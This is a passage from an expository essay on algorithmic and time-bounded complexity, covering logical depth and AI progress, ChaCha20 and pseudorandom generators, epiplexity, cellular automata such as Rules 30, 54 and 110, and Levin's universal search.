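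The argument works well for their own example, spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things could appear from lifeless matter within days. Lifeless broth is shallow and bacteria are deep, so the change should take a very long time. But even here the argument relies on the physical version of the law, which Bennett calls "putative". He proved the law for computers, and applying it to broth assumes that a computer could simulate the chemistry without needing vastly more steps.

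The argument is much weaker for technology, because the law is stated in computation steps, not years. A processor that performs a billion steps per second needs about 32 years for 10^18 steps, but a million such processors need about 17 minutes if the work divides evenly among them. When the physicist Seth Lloyd asked Bennett whether a beer-can pull-tab is as complex as the civilisation that made it, Bennett replied that this depends partly on whether the definition uses a serial or a parallel machine. On a serial machine, all the work of a million processors counts towards depth, so a large data centre can make something very deep in an afternoon. The same product may be far shallower on a parallel machine, where work done side by side adds no depth, and the law then hardly restricts it. Neither definition gives a minimum number of years. Nor does a long history guarantee depth, since an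 old rock, Bennett's example, is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate how it aged.

The law also applies only to systems that start out shallow. If someone adds a single bacterium to Bennett's flask, the flask soon fills with bacteria without breaking the law, because the first bacterium was already almost as deep as the full culture. An AI system trained on human writing is in a similar position. Delahaye and Vidal give a library as an example of an object with enormous computational content, because so many people's thinking went into the books. The law doesn't prevent a fast process from turning a library into something else that is deep.

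Input can make a shallow system deep in one short step. If x is a deep string and r is a string of coin flips of the same length, flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1 gives a third string, y. Both r and y look like noise and are almost certainly shallow, but flipping the bits of y wherever r has a 1 gives back x. A computer that holds only r is therefore shallow, yet it can print x moments after it receives y. The slow growth law still holds, because r and y were already deep as a pair. An argument from the law therefore has to consider the starting program together with everything the system will ever read.

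Depth is also different from capability. Bennett uses the pull-tab as an example of a worthless object that is deep, because it is implausible except as a by-product of evolution and a civilisation. The output of his search is also deep, though nobody has a use for it.

A large gain in performance may need almost no depth. A string of n bits can't be deep with much more than n bits of significance, because a program that contains the string and prints it is fast and at most about n bits longer than the shortest program for it. Any short algorithm is therefore shallow at high significance levels, however hard it was to discover. Machin's formula for pi, for example, is only slightly longer than the slow series but much faster. The slow-growth law doesn't rule out improvements like this one.

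One theorem does connect depth with usefulness, and it is the best support for applying the slow-growth law to capability. Doty and Moser prove that a sequence of answers is polynomial-time deep if looking things up in it lets a computer quickly settle a substantial share of the questions solvable in exponential time. By the slow-growth law, simple translations can't produce such a sequence from a shallow one. But this standard of usefulness is far too demanding for AI. Doty and Moser also show that no sequence computable within that same exponential time limit meets it, so a system could be far better than people at science or engineering and still fall short.

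Even where depth is relevant, nobody can measure it reliably. Proving that an object is deep takes an exponential amount of work, and proving that one is shallow is impossible in general, because it would require showing that some quick program for the object is nearly incompressible. A forecaster therefore can't measure the depth of a trained AI system and work out how much computation a better one would need. Bennett's method does give an upper limit on depth when the process is known. If a computer can simulate the whole process from a shallow start in t steps, the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t. So the law limits how much depth a given amount of computation can create, and that limit rises as fast as computing power does.

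Delahaye and Vidal write that the growth of complexity has accelerated since life began, as DNA, nervous systems, language, writing and computers each provided better ways to store and process information. Evolution can build on what it has already stored instead of starting from scratch each time. Their account is therefore compatible with fast technological change, despite their remark that new structures can't appear quickly.

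*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that this account treats as one. In the first kind, a system's later achievements may lie further and further from its starting point, while inherited products reduce the work each one takes. In the second kind, the system gets better at improving, so that a successor it helped create can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether the second kind occurs, which logical depth doesn't measure.

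## Short programs whose output looks random

Some strings have a program that is both short and fast, but no known method can find that program from the string in a reasonable time. Modern encryption relies on strings like these.

### A gigabyte from 256 bits

D. J. Bernstein designed the cipher ChaCha20, and *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) sets out the version for internet use. ChaCha20 stretches a secret 256-bit key into a long string of bits called a keystream. A sender flips the bits of a message wherever the keystream has a 1, and a receiver with the same key flips them back.

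The cipher works on 16 numbers of 32 bits each. Eight hold the key, four are constants, one counts blocks, and three hold a number that the sender must never reuse with the same key. The basic operation, a quarter round, takes four of the 16 numbers, called a, b, c and d. It adds b to a and drops any carry beyond 32 bits. It then flips the bits of d wherever a has a 1, and rotates d by 16 places. Three similar steps follow, with other pairs and rotations. After 80 quarter rounds, the cipher adds the 16 starting numbers to the 16 results, which gives a block of 512 bits. Without that last addition, anyone could run the steps backwards and read off the key. To make the next block, the cipher raises the counter by one and starts again.

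A quarter round takes 12 simple operations, and a whole block takes 976. Generating a gigabyte requires 15,625,000 blocks, or about 15 billion operations, which takes about 15 seconds at a billion operations per second.

A program that prints this gigabyte has to contain the key, the rules above and the number of blocks. In an ordinary programming language, this takes a few thousand bits, while the output is 8 billion bits long. So K(x) is at most a few thousand bits, and so is K^t(x) for any time limit t long enough to run the cipher. Levin's Kt(x) adds only 34 bits for the running time. The string is also shallow in Bennett's sense, because its short program runs quickly.

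To an observer without the key, the gigabyte looks like 8 billion coin flips, and file compressors cannot shrink it. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77, so a machine that tests 10^18 keys per second would take about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. An observer with unlimited time would find the key from a single block. There are 2^512 possible blocks and only 2^256 keys, so a wrong key would almost certainly fail to reproduce the block.

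K^t doesn't register this difficulty because its time limit covers running the program, not finding it.

### Shift registers

A short program can also produce output that only looks irregular. A linear-feedback shift register, for example, holds a row of L bits. At each step it outputs the oldest bit and adds a new one. The new bit is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

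A four-bit register starts with 1000 and computes each new bit as the XOR of the bits three and four places back. It outputs 100010011010111 and then repeats. No four-bit register of this kind can run for more than 15 steps without repeating, because it has only 16 states and the all-zero state never changes.

Now suppose an observer knows that the register holds four bits, but not which positions it uses. The first eight bits of output, 10001001, are enough to find out:

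1. The fifth bit is 1. The only 1 among the four bits before it is four places back, so the rule uses that position.
2. The sixth bit is 0, and the only 1 among the four before it is one place back. The rule doesn't use that position.
3. The seventh bit is 0, with the only 1 two places back, so the rule doesn't use that position either.
4. The eighth bit is 1, with the only 1 three places back, so the rule uses that position.

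The equations are usually more complicated than this, and the observer may not know how long the register is. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm handles both problems. It reads the output bit by bit, keeps the shortest register that fits the bits so far, and corrects that register whenever it mispredicts a bit. If the true register holds L bits, 2L bits of output are enough to determine the rule, and the number of steps grows only as the square of L.

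A well-chosen 256-bit linear feedback shift register runs for 2^256 − 1 steps before repeating. Over that cycle, its output contains exactly one more 1 than 0, so it would easily pass a test that counts digits. But anyone with 512 bits of the output can compute all the rest in a few hundred thousand operations. ChaCha20 resists this attack because its mix of additions with carries and bit flips doesn't lead to simple linear equations. Designers can also combine registers. In C. G. Günther's alternating step generator of 1987, the output of one register determines which of two others moves forward.

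### Pseudorandom generators and one-way functions

Passing a list of known tests is weak evidence that a program's output looks random, because someone may invent a better test. Cryptographers instead define security against every test that stays within a given limit on computation.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer output of n bits. A test receives either an output of G or n coin flips, and outputs yes or no. Its advantage, ε, is the difference between its chances of outputting yes in the two cases. In the standard definition, G is secure if the advantage of every polynomial-time test (one that takes at most some fixed power of k steps) eventually falls below 1/k^c for every c as k grows.

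A one-way function f is quick to compute but hard to invert. If x is chosen at random, no polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) can find an input that produces it, except with tiny probability. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

A secure pseudorandom generator whose output is much longer than its seed is a one-way function. Anyone who could invert it could tell its outputs from random strings by trying to recover a seed and running the generator on it again. This would reproduce the generator's outputs, but it would fail for almost every random string because almost none have a seed. Conversely, anyone with a one-way function can build a pseudorandom generator from it.

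Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P equals NP, they don't, because an input that is quick to check would also be quick to find. Security against all polynomial-time observers therefore rests on an unproved assumption. The evidence for ChaCha20's security is that cryptographers have analysed it closely without finding a practical attack. Nir and Langley present it partly as a standby in case someone finds a weakness in AES, the most widely used cipher.

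Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for any polynomial time limit t(n) that exceeds n by at least a fixed percentage, one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is "mildly hard" to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every polynomial-time algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. Some connection is to be expected, because an algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would recognise a generator's output, which has a program little longer than the seed. But the theorem goes much further, since generator outputs are so rare that an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right about nearly every string.

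*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) examines how hard it is to find such programs. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of strings that each have a short, fast program, but every polynomial-time method fails to find one for almost all of them. Other strings are easier, and Silva's system recovered a program for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences taken from integer sequences and cellular automata. Silva also describes programs with k hidden yes-or-no choices, where any single mistake gives a score of zero. Guessing and scoring takes about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, but as with the shift register, an observer can work backwards from the output, here recovering every choice from the first number with a few arithmetic operations per choice.

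### A generator with a proof

If the observer is limited in memory instead of time, a generator can be proved to work without any unproved assumption. In *Pseudorandom generators for space-bounded computation*, Nisan (1990) built one that stretches on the order of S·log R random bits into R bits that look random to any algorithm that has S bits of memory and reads the R bits once, in order. A randomised program with little memory receives its coin flips in this way, as *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains.

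The seed consists of one random block x and k random hash functions, which are simple rules for turning one block into another. *Pseudorandom Hashing for Space-bounded Computation with Applications in Streaming* (2023) describes how the output doubles with each hash function. With one, the output is x, h₁(x). With two, the generator repeats this pattern starting from h₂(x), which gives four blocks:

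x, h₁(x), h₂(x), h₁(h₂(x))

A third hash function gives eight blocks, and k of them give 2^k.

To make a gigabyte, the generator can use 1,000-bit blocks and 23 hash functions of the form h(x) = ax + b, in a number system with 2^1000 elements. Each function takes 2,000 bits to write down, so with a 1,000-bit starting block the seed has 47,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. A standard calculation shows that an observer who carries at most 100 bits of memory from one block to the next has an advantage below one in a million in telling the output from random bits, even with unlimited time.

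An observer with a few thousand bits of memory can do far better. The first four blocks contain two inputs to h₁ and the two matching outputs, which is enough to solve for a and b. From then on, the observer can compute every second block from the one before it.

For an n-bit output and an observer with about log n bits of memory, the seed length is of order (log n)². In principle a seed of order log n should be enough. Cohen, Doron and Goldgraber (2026), in *A Forward–Backward Weight Analysis of INW for Permutation Branching Programs*, report that nobody has improved on (log n)² in general, even for observers with only two bits of memory. They reach order log n for observers that have a fixed amount of memory and take only reversible steps. They also report that OpenAI has announced a proof that deterministic programs can replace randomised ones that use about log n bits of memory, using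 only a constant factor more memory. The proposed proof doesn't rely on a better generator, so finding one remains an open problem.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

K(x) and K^t(x) are both tiny for a gigabyte of ChaCha20 output, so neither measures how random it looks. In January 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced two measures that depend on what an observer can work out in limited time. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) uses the same definitions.

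Let X be a random n-bit string, drawn from some source. A model is a program that can state the probability of any string and also draw samples, both within T steps. If a model gives a string x the probability P(x), a code based on the model needs about log₂(1/P(x)) bits for x. The total cost of a model is its own length plus the average number of bits it needs for the data:

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

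Let P* be the model with the lowest total, or the shortest such model if there is a tie. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures the structure an observer can learn in the time available. The average number of bits needed to encode the data with P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what stays unpredictable. A string of n coin flips has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a short program that gives every string the same probability.

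Both measures apply to a source, not to a single string, because a model can contain a fixed key and predict the whole gigabyte. When the key is chosen at random, a model that contains one particular key almost always has the wrong one.

Finzi and colleagues' Theorem 9 covers a secure generator G with a random k-bit seed, written U_k. If no polynomial-time test has an advantage above ε, then for polynomial-time observers

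H(G(U_k)) > n − 2 − nε and S(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. The output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as n coin flips, and almost no epiplexity.

The proof turns any good model into a test. Suppose a model saves at least t bits on some strings by giving each a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and coin flips produce one with probability at most 2^(−t). The generator's probability of producing one can be at most ε higher, because otherwise checking the model's probability would be a test with too large an advantage. Adding up these bounds for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that the average saving is at most about 1 + nε bits. Epiplexity must also be small, because the total description length is never much more than n bits and the data alone takes up nearly all of it.

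If no feasible test has an advantage above 2^(−100) against ChaCha20, then by the same reasoning the time-bounded entropy of the gigabyte is within a few bits of 8 billion. Its ordinary entropy, which ignores running time, is at most 256 bits.

Theorem 12 compares the output with the seed:

H(G(U_k)) − H(U_k) > n − k − nε − c

A deterministic program can therefore raise time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to about 8 billion, although it can raise K(x) by little more than its own length. The large increase is possible only because the generator is hard to run backwards. If a transformation has a short, fast inverse, an observer can undo it and use the old model, so the total description length rises by little more than the length of the inverse.

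Proving that a source has a large amount of epiplexity is much harder. Theorem 10 shows that if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a program whose output looks random to anyone without its key. Each string from the source consists of a random m-bit input and the function's much longer output. The key is also m bits long and is the same for every string. A model that contains the key needs about 2m bits in total, m for the key and m for the input. Each model without the key does well for only a tiny share of possible keys, and there are few programs of up to log m bits. So for some key, all of those short programs do worse than the model that contains it, and the best model must be longer than log m bits.

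For a gigabyte, log₂ n is only about 33. The true epiplexity of such a source may be close to m, since the key has m bits. The proof can't show this because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, while the assumption guarantees only that a test's advantage shrinks faster than any polynomial. If the advantage were as small as 2^(−√m), the same counting would give a bound of about √m bits. The proof also doesn't identify the key.

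Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on data such as the output of cellular automata. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's prediction error on each new piece of data during training, subtracts the error the finished network would have made, and adds up the differences. Keystream scores zero because the network never improves, and simple patterns score low because it stops improving almost at once. Data scores high only if the network keeps improving for a long time. This method isn't rigorous and typically gives values several times larger than the more careful alternative, but the two usually rank datasets similarly.

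### Complexity without capability

The generators differ greatly in how random their output looks to a polynomial-time observer, even though all of their programs are short:

| Source of the gigabyte | Program length, including any seed | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | about 8 billion bits | about 8 billion bits |
| ChaCha20 with a random key | a few thousand bits | about 8 billion bits, if the cipher is secure |
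| 256-bit shift register with a random rule and start | a few thousand bits | at most about 512 bits |
| Nisan's generator with a random seed | about 50,000 bits | at most about 47,000 bits |

None of these sources has an epiplexity above a few thousand bits, so an observer can learn little from any of them. However, a string with high time-bounded entropy can still contain meaningful content. An encrypted library, for example, looks just as random to a reader without the key.

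Apparent complexity also takes very little computation to produce. ChaCha20's output reaches nearly the maximum apparent complexity in 15 seconds, and running it longer produces more output without making the program better at anything. If an AI system's output became harder to predict or compress, that alone would not show that the system had become more capable.

The correct answers to a million open yes-or-no questions in mathematics would fit in a million bits. The stream cipher ChaCha20 can generate that many bits in about two milliseconds, but only about half of them would match the correct answers.

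## Simple rules on a finite grid of cells

An expert designed ChaCha20 to hide every pattern in its output. Much simpler rules, which nobody designed for that purpose, can also produce output that looks random.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, called elementary, the cells form a single row and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each pattern. A rule can therefore be written in eight bits, and there are 256 rules. Like the 44 bits for the five-state Turing machine, these eight bits don't include the simulator.

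### Rule 30 by hand

This is the whole of Rule 30:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from reading the bottom row, 00011110, as a binary number. The rule has a short formula, left XOR (centre OR right). It first produces a 1 if the cell or its right neighbour holds a 1, and a 0 otherwise. It then flips that result if the left neighbour holds a 1.

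| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

At step 1, for example, the centre cell and both its neighbours hold a 1. The OR gives a 1 and the left neighbour flips it, so the centre cell holds a 0 at step 2.

The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody has found a pattern in it. Wolfram counts 500,025,038 ones among its first billion values in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). Every block of 22 bits appears within the first 59 million values, about as soon as it would in coin flips. For many years, his company's software used Rule 30 on finite rows to generate random numbers.

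A computer can store only a finite row, so programmers often join the ends into a ring. A ring of n cells has only 2^n possible patterns, so every rule must start repeating within 2^n steps. On a ring of four cells, Rule 30 turns 1000 into 1101 and then into 0001, the starting pattern moved one place left. The pattern therefore returns to 1000 after eight steps, half the maximum of 16. On larger rings, Wolfram found that the period is roughly 2^(0.63n). If that holds for 100 cells, the pattern takes about 9 × 10^18 steps to repeat, or nearly 300 years at a billion steps per second.

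On an endless row, Rule 30 need not repeat. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. For neighbouring columns, the proof rearranges the rule's formula to calculate a cell from the two columns to its right. If two neighbouring columns repeated, every column further left would therefore repeat with the same period. But a column far enough to the left holds only 0s for longer than that period before the growing pattern reaches it and puts a 1 there, which a column with that period could not do. This argument requires two columns, and whether the centre column alone ever becomes periodic was one of three questions about Rule 30 for which Wolfram offered prizes in 2019.

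### What universality requires

Rule 110 can compute anything a Turing machine can. Under this rule, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours hold a 1. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for turning any Turing machine into a starting row. The row has a central pattern, with a second pattern repeating forever to its left and a third to its right.

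The eight bits of Rule 110 are more like hardware than a program. To make the rule compute something, somebody has to write a program into the starting row, and the length of that program has to be counted along with the eight bits. The row also has to be endless, because on a ring of n cells Rule 110, like any other rule, starts repeating within 2^n steps.

The same conditions apply to Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a two-dimensional grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called guns, emit an endless stream of gliders. With a suitable starting pattern and unlimited space, Life can carry out any computation. This property, called universality, doesn't guarantee that a random starting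 pattern will compute anything.

In a variant of Life, a cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on, and never turns off. *Life Without Death is P-complete* shows how to build logic circuits from growing "ladders" of cells that turn or block each other. It also proves that no general method can predict the variant's long-term behaviour on an endless grid that starts with a repeating background. On a finite grid, however, every step that changes anything turns on at least one more cell, so a grid of a million cells must stop changing within a million steps.

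### Looking for shortcuts

According to Wolfram Science's *P completeness*, the value of one cell after t steps generally depends on 2t + 1 starting cells. Finding that value by simulating every step takes on the order of t² cell updates, or t steps on a parallel computer with a processor for each cell.

According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, a real shortcut would let a parallel computer with a reasonable number of processors predict t steps of the automaton in about log t steps, or some fixed power of log t. When t is one million, the square of log₂ t is only about 400.

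Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that any problem a serial computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated quickly into a question about what Rule 110 does. Such a shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore be a shortcut for all of those problems. Most theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from these results that there are no shortcuts for Rule 110.

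P-completeness also allows more modest shortcuts. For any number k, *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs a P-complete automaton that takes n^k steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Simulating the Turing machine directly would avoid most of that work. If k is 2, a million steps of the automaton correspond to a thousand steps of the machine.

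The theorem also covers all possible starting rows together. One particular row, such as a single 1 among 0s, may be easy to predict.

### Computational irreducibility

Rule 150 has a shortcut. The rule sets a cell to 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and to 0 otherwise. Starting from a single 1, and counting the starting row as row 1, the cell just right of the centre in row n is 1 exactly when n ends in an odd number of zeros in binary. Finding that cell's value in row 1,000,000 therefore only requires checking the end of a 20-bit number, while simulation would take about 10^12 cell updates.

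Rule 150 sets each cell to the remainder of p + q + r after division by 2, where p, q and r are the current values of the left, centre and right cells. Rule 30 does the same with p + q + r + qr. The product qr makes Rule 30 nonlinear, so the simple algebra that works for Rule 150 no longer applies, much as mixing additions with bit flips protects ChaCha20 from the attack that breaks linear shift registers.

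Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find its later states with much less work than running it. One of his prize questions asks for a proof that computing the nth value of the centre column takes at least on the order of n steps. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates, so a much faster method could exist even if this were proved. He also notes that almost all the proven lower bounds on the work a computation needs are weak.

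Computational irreducibility is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, explain why two obvious definitions fail. The first, that every method must pass through all the earlier states, fails because a program could pass through slightly altered versions of those states and correct only the last one. The automaton would then not count as irreducible, even though the program saved no work. The second, that no program can be faster than the automaton, fails because a Turing machine can always be sped up by any constant factor, for example by packing several cells into one symbol. Also, the fastest program for any single result is one that contains the answer and prints it, so irreducibility makes sense only for an endless series of results.

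Zwirn and Delahaye's own definition of irreducibility allows a program's intermediate results to differ from the automaton's earlier states, as long as those states are easy to work out from the results. They prove that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no method can find its nth state faster than simulation. The proof doesn't show that Rule 30 is irreducible in this sense.

The result for universal machines is firmer. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no program can do a universal Turing machine's work more than about (log n)² times faster. Otherwise, every problem could be solved faster than its known minimum time.

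The same reasoning gives a weaker limit for Rule 110. Figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 takes on the order of t² log t steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Given a short description of the starting row, a serial program that could always predict T steps of Rule 110 in far fewer than √T steps would therefore speed up Turing machines by more than the theorem allows. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but √T is far below the number of steps a full simulation takes.

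### Blurring the picture

An observer may be able to predict a large-scale feature of an automaton without knowing the state of every cell. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* looks for such features by grouping neighbouring cells into larger ones. In Rule 110, one pattern of these larger cells can appear during the first 12 steps but never afterwards, so an observer can predict that it will be absent from then on. This prediction is trivial, but it holds even though no general method can settle every question about Rule 110's long-term behaviour.

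Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, used blurring to measure how complex a pattern looks. They simulated cream mixing into coffee on a two-dimensional grid, starting with all the cream on top. In one version, each step swaps two randomly chosen neighbouring cells with different contents. In another, the cream particles move at random without affecting each other.

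The swaps make the exact state harder to describe until it resembles noise. Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure that would be low for both the separate layers and the final mixture, so they averaged the contents over small regions and estimated how far the averaged grid could be compressed. They call the result apparent complexity. The separate layers and the final mixture both compress well, but the tendrils that form partway through mixing do not.

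In the version with swaps, apparent complexity rose and then fell. Its peak was comparable to the width of the cup, so a cup 100 cells wide and 100 deep would peak at around 100, although it has 10,000 cells. Aaronson and colleagues proved that apparent complexity never becomes large if the particles don't interact. For interacting particles, they had only numerical evidence and left a proof as an open problem.

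A physicist would call the cup a closed system because nothing enters or leaves it, but the random swaps add new information at every step. The cup does not keep getting more complex with time. The result depends on the choice of blur. Sophistication, Koppel's measure of structure, doesn't require that choice, but it stays low throughout. Because the program is short, the set of its likely outputs at any moment has a short description, and the actual state is a typical member of that set. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that a version of sophistication with limits on computation might avoid this problem.

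### Training language models on Rules 15, 30 and 54

Epiplexity, the length of the model that best compresses the data within a time budget, is one such measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested it on elementary cellular automata. They started with random rows of 64 cells and ran each for 1,000 steps to get past the atypical early patterns. They then trained small language models (transformers with one to nine layers) to predict from the resulting row what the row would be 48 steps later. The estimates below are for 100 million tokens of data.

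| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low | soon reaches the best possible prediction |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | maximal | almost none | makes no progress |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | medium | high | keeps improving slowly with more computation |

Rule 15 is easy because the 48 flips cancel out, so the later row is the earlier one moved 48 places to the right. The formulas for Rules 30 and 54 differ only in which cell is outside the OR, yet Rule 54 produces gliders and other recognisable shapes, and a model can learn how they move and what happens when they collide. An observer can therefore learn very different amounts from very similar programs run for the same number of steps.

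The result for Rule 30 depends heavily on the kind of observer. A program that simply applies the rule predicts the later row perfectly after 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less computation than training a language model requires. By the formal definition, the entropy that remains for an observer with that budget is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues' estimate is much too high here because it covers only neural networks. In another of their experiments, a language model did learn to predict eight steps of Rule 30, so the rule is learnable and the difficulty lies in the number of steps.

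### Hidden starting bits

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues made Rule 30 harder to predict by hiding the first h bits of the starting row from the model, with h between 0 and 5. They ran the rule for only four steps on 32 cells, and the model had to predict the final row one cell at a time.

With h bits missing, there are 2^h equally likely starting rows, so even a perfect predictor has h bits of uncertainty about the final row. The models reached that level for every h, but the training computation they needed grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues note that this is consistent with trying all 2^h possible starts (32 when h is 5) and eliminating those that conflict with the cells of the final row revealed so far.

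Epiplexity also increased with h, although the program that generates the data hardly changes. The program runs the rule forwards and then deletes a few bits, but to predict the result, a model must infer what those bits could have been. A model can therefore contain more structure than the program that produced its training data.

Six values of h show a trend, but they don't prove that every method needs exponential time. For some cellular automata, finding a starting row that leads to a given result is known to be NP-complete, and so probably very hard. Wolfram wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether Rule 30 was one of them.

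### When a model can unroll the steps

Finzi and colleagues' most striking result concerns Rule 54, this time with 64 steps on 64 cells. Some models had to predict the final row directly. Others, called looped models in the paper, first had to write out intermediate rows at regular intervals and could use each one to predict the next.

Intermediate rows help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and passes information through them once, in order, to produce each output. Wider layers allow more work in parallel but don't add stages, and each step of the automaton needs the result of the step before. The models had at most 32 layers, so a model that predicts the final row directly has to compress several of the 64 steps into a single layer. Writing out a row gives the model another pass through all its layers, starting from a later state of the automaton.

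The table shows how much the intermediate rows simplify each prediction:

| Rows the model writes, including the last | Steps between rows | Earlier cells that can affect one cell | Possible patterns of those cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | all 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | about 8.6 billion |
| 8 | 8 | 17 | 131,072 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 | 512 |

With 16 rows, a model only has to learn what happens to nine cells over four steps, and it can reuse that knowledge 16 times. Models that wrote two, four or eight rows did no better than those that predicted the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues think the savings were too small to offset the extra rows, which count towards both the time budget and the description length.

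At low computing budgets, direct prediction worked best. As the budget grew, these models compressed the data better and their epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the models learning a growing number of approximate regularities, such as kinds of glider and the results of their collisions. Each regularity improves the predictions a little and makes the model longer.

Beyond a certain compute budget, the models that wrote 16 rows improved abruptly, with sharp drops in both total description length and epiplexity. A model with enough compute to unroll the steps no longer needs a long catalogue of gliders, because applying a short exact rule repeatedly gives the right answer. Below that budget, the same approach did worse, probably because the models lacked the compute to carry it through. Finzi and colleagues present this explanation as likely, based on how the description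 lengths changed with the budget.

The catalogue of gliders is useful only to an observer with limited time. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, propose a measure of emergence with no time limit. For each model length, they consider the smallest set of candidate strings to which a model of that length can narrow the data. They regard emergence as marked by several separate drops in the size of this set as the models get longer. For Rule 54 with a known starting row, a very short model already narrows the data down to one string. The set cannot shrink further, so their measure would not register the gliders.

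This is a real example of a sudden gain from a gradual increase in computation, but it depended heavily on the researchers' guidance. They chose how many rows the models should write and trained them on the correct intermediate rows, so the models didn't learn on their own that unrolling would help. The gain is also bounded, since no model can improve on the exact rule. Finzi and colleagues consider such a drop unusual. For natural data such as text, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, because models can rarely find a short exact rule.

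## Short programs that can solve any problem, and what they cost

Unlike the short programs discussed so far, some short programs can, in theory, solve every problem in a very broad class. Most come with a proof that they are as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor or a constant delay. But these constants are usually too large for any physical computer.

### Levin's universal search

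Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, works on any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Given a fast program f and a target x, it searches for an input w with f(w) = x. For example, w could be the prime factors of a number or, if f is a proof checker, a proof of a theorem.

The search goes through programs that might print w. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

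1. In phase i, take every program of at most i bits.
2. Run each program of length l for 2^(i−l) steps. A program of i bits gets one step, a program of i − 1 bits gets two, and so on.
3. Whenever a program halts, check its output with f, and stop if it is a solution.
4. If no program succeeds, start phase i + 1.

The search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, and phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps in total.

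Suppose some program of l bits can find and check a solution in t steps. The search succeeds no later than the first phase i in which 2^(i−l) is at least t. In that phase 2^i is less than 2 × 2^l × t, so all the phases together take less than 4 × 2^l × t steps. If the program has 10 bits and needs 1,000 steps, the search finishes by phase 20, within about two million steps.

Nobody has to know the program in advance, and the factor 2^l is the same for every x. If P equals NP, universal search already finds solutions to all such problems in polynomial time, even if nobody ever identifies the program that finds them.

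The factor itself is the problem. The table assumes a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second and a program that needs only a single step:

| Length of the program that solves the problem | Time for about 2^l steps |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | a millionth of a second |
| 60 bits | about a second |
| 80 bits | two weeks |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe |

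If the 100-bit program needs a billion steps instead of one, the search takes 40 trillion years. A 100-bit program is also very short, since even a compact description of a cipher takes a few thousand bits.

### Can the factor shrink?

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the running time of methods like Levin's could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially. For universal search in general, this would prove that P equals NP. A program little more than n bits long can contain any n-bit solution and print it, so a search whose running time grew only polynomially with program length would find that program in polynomial time.

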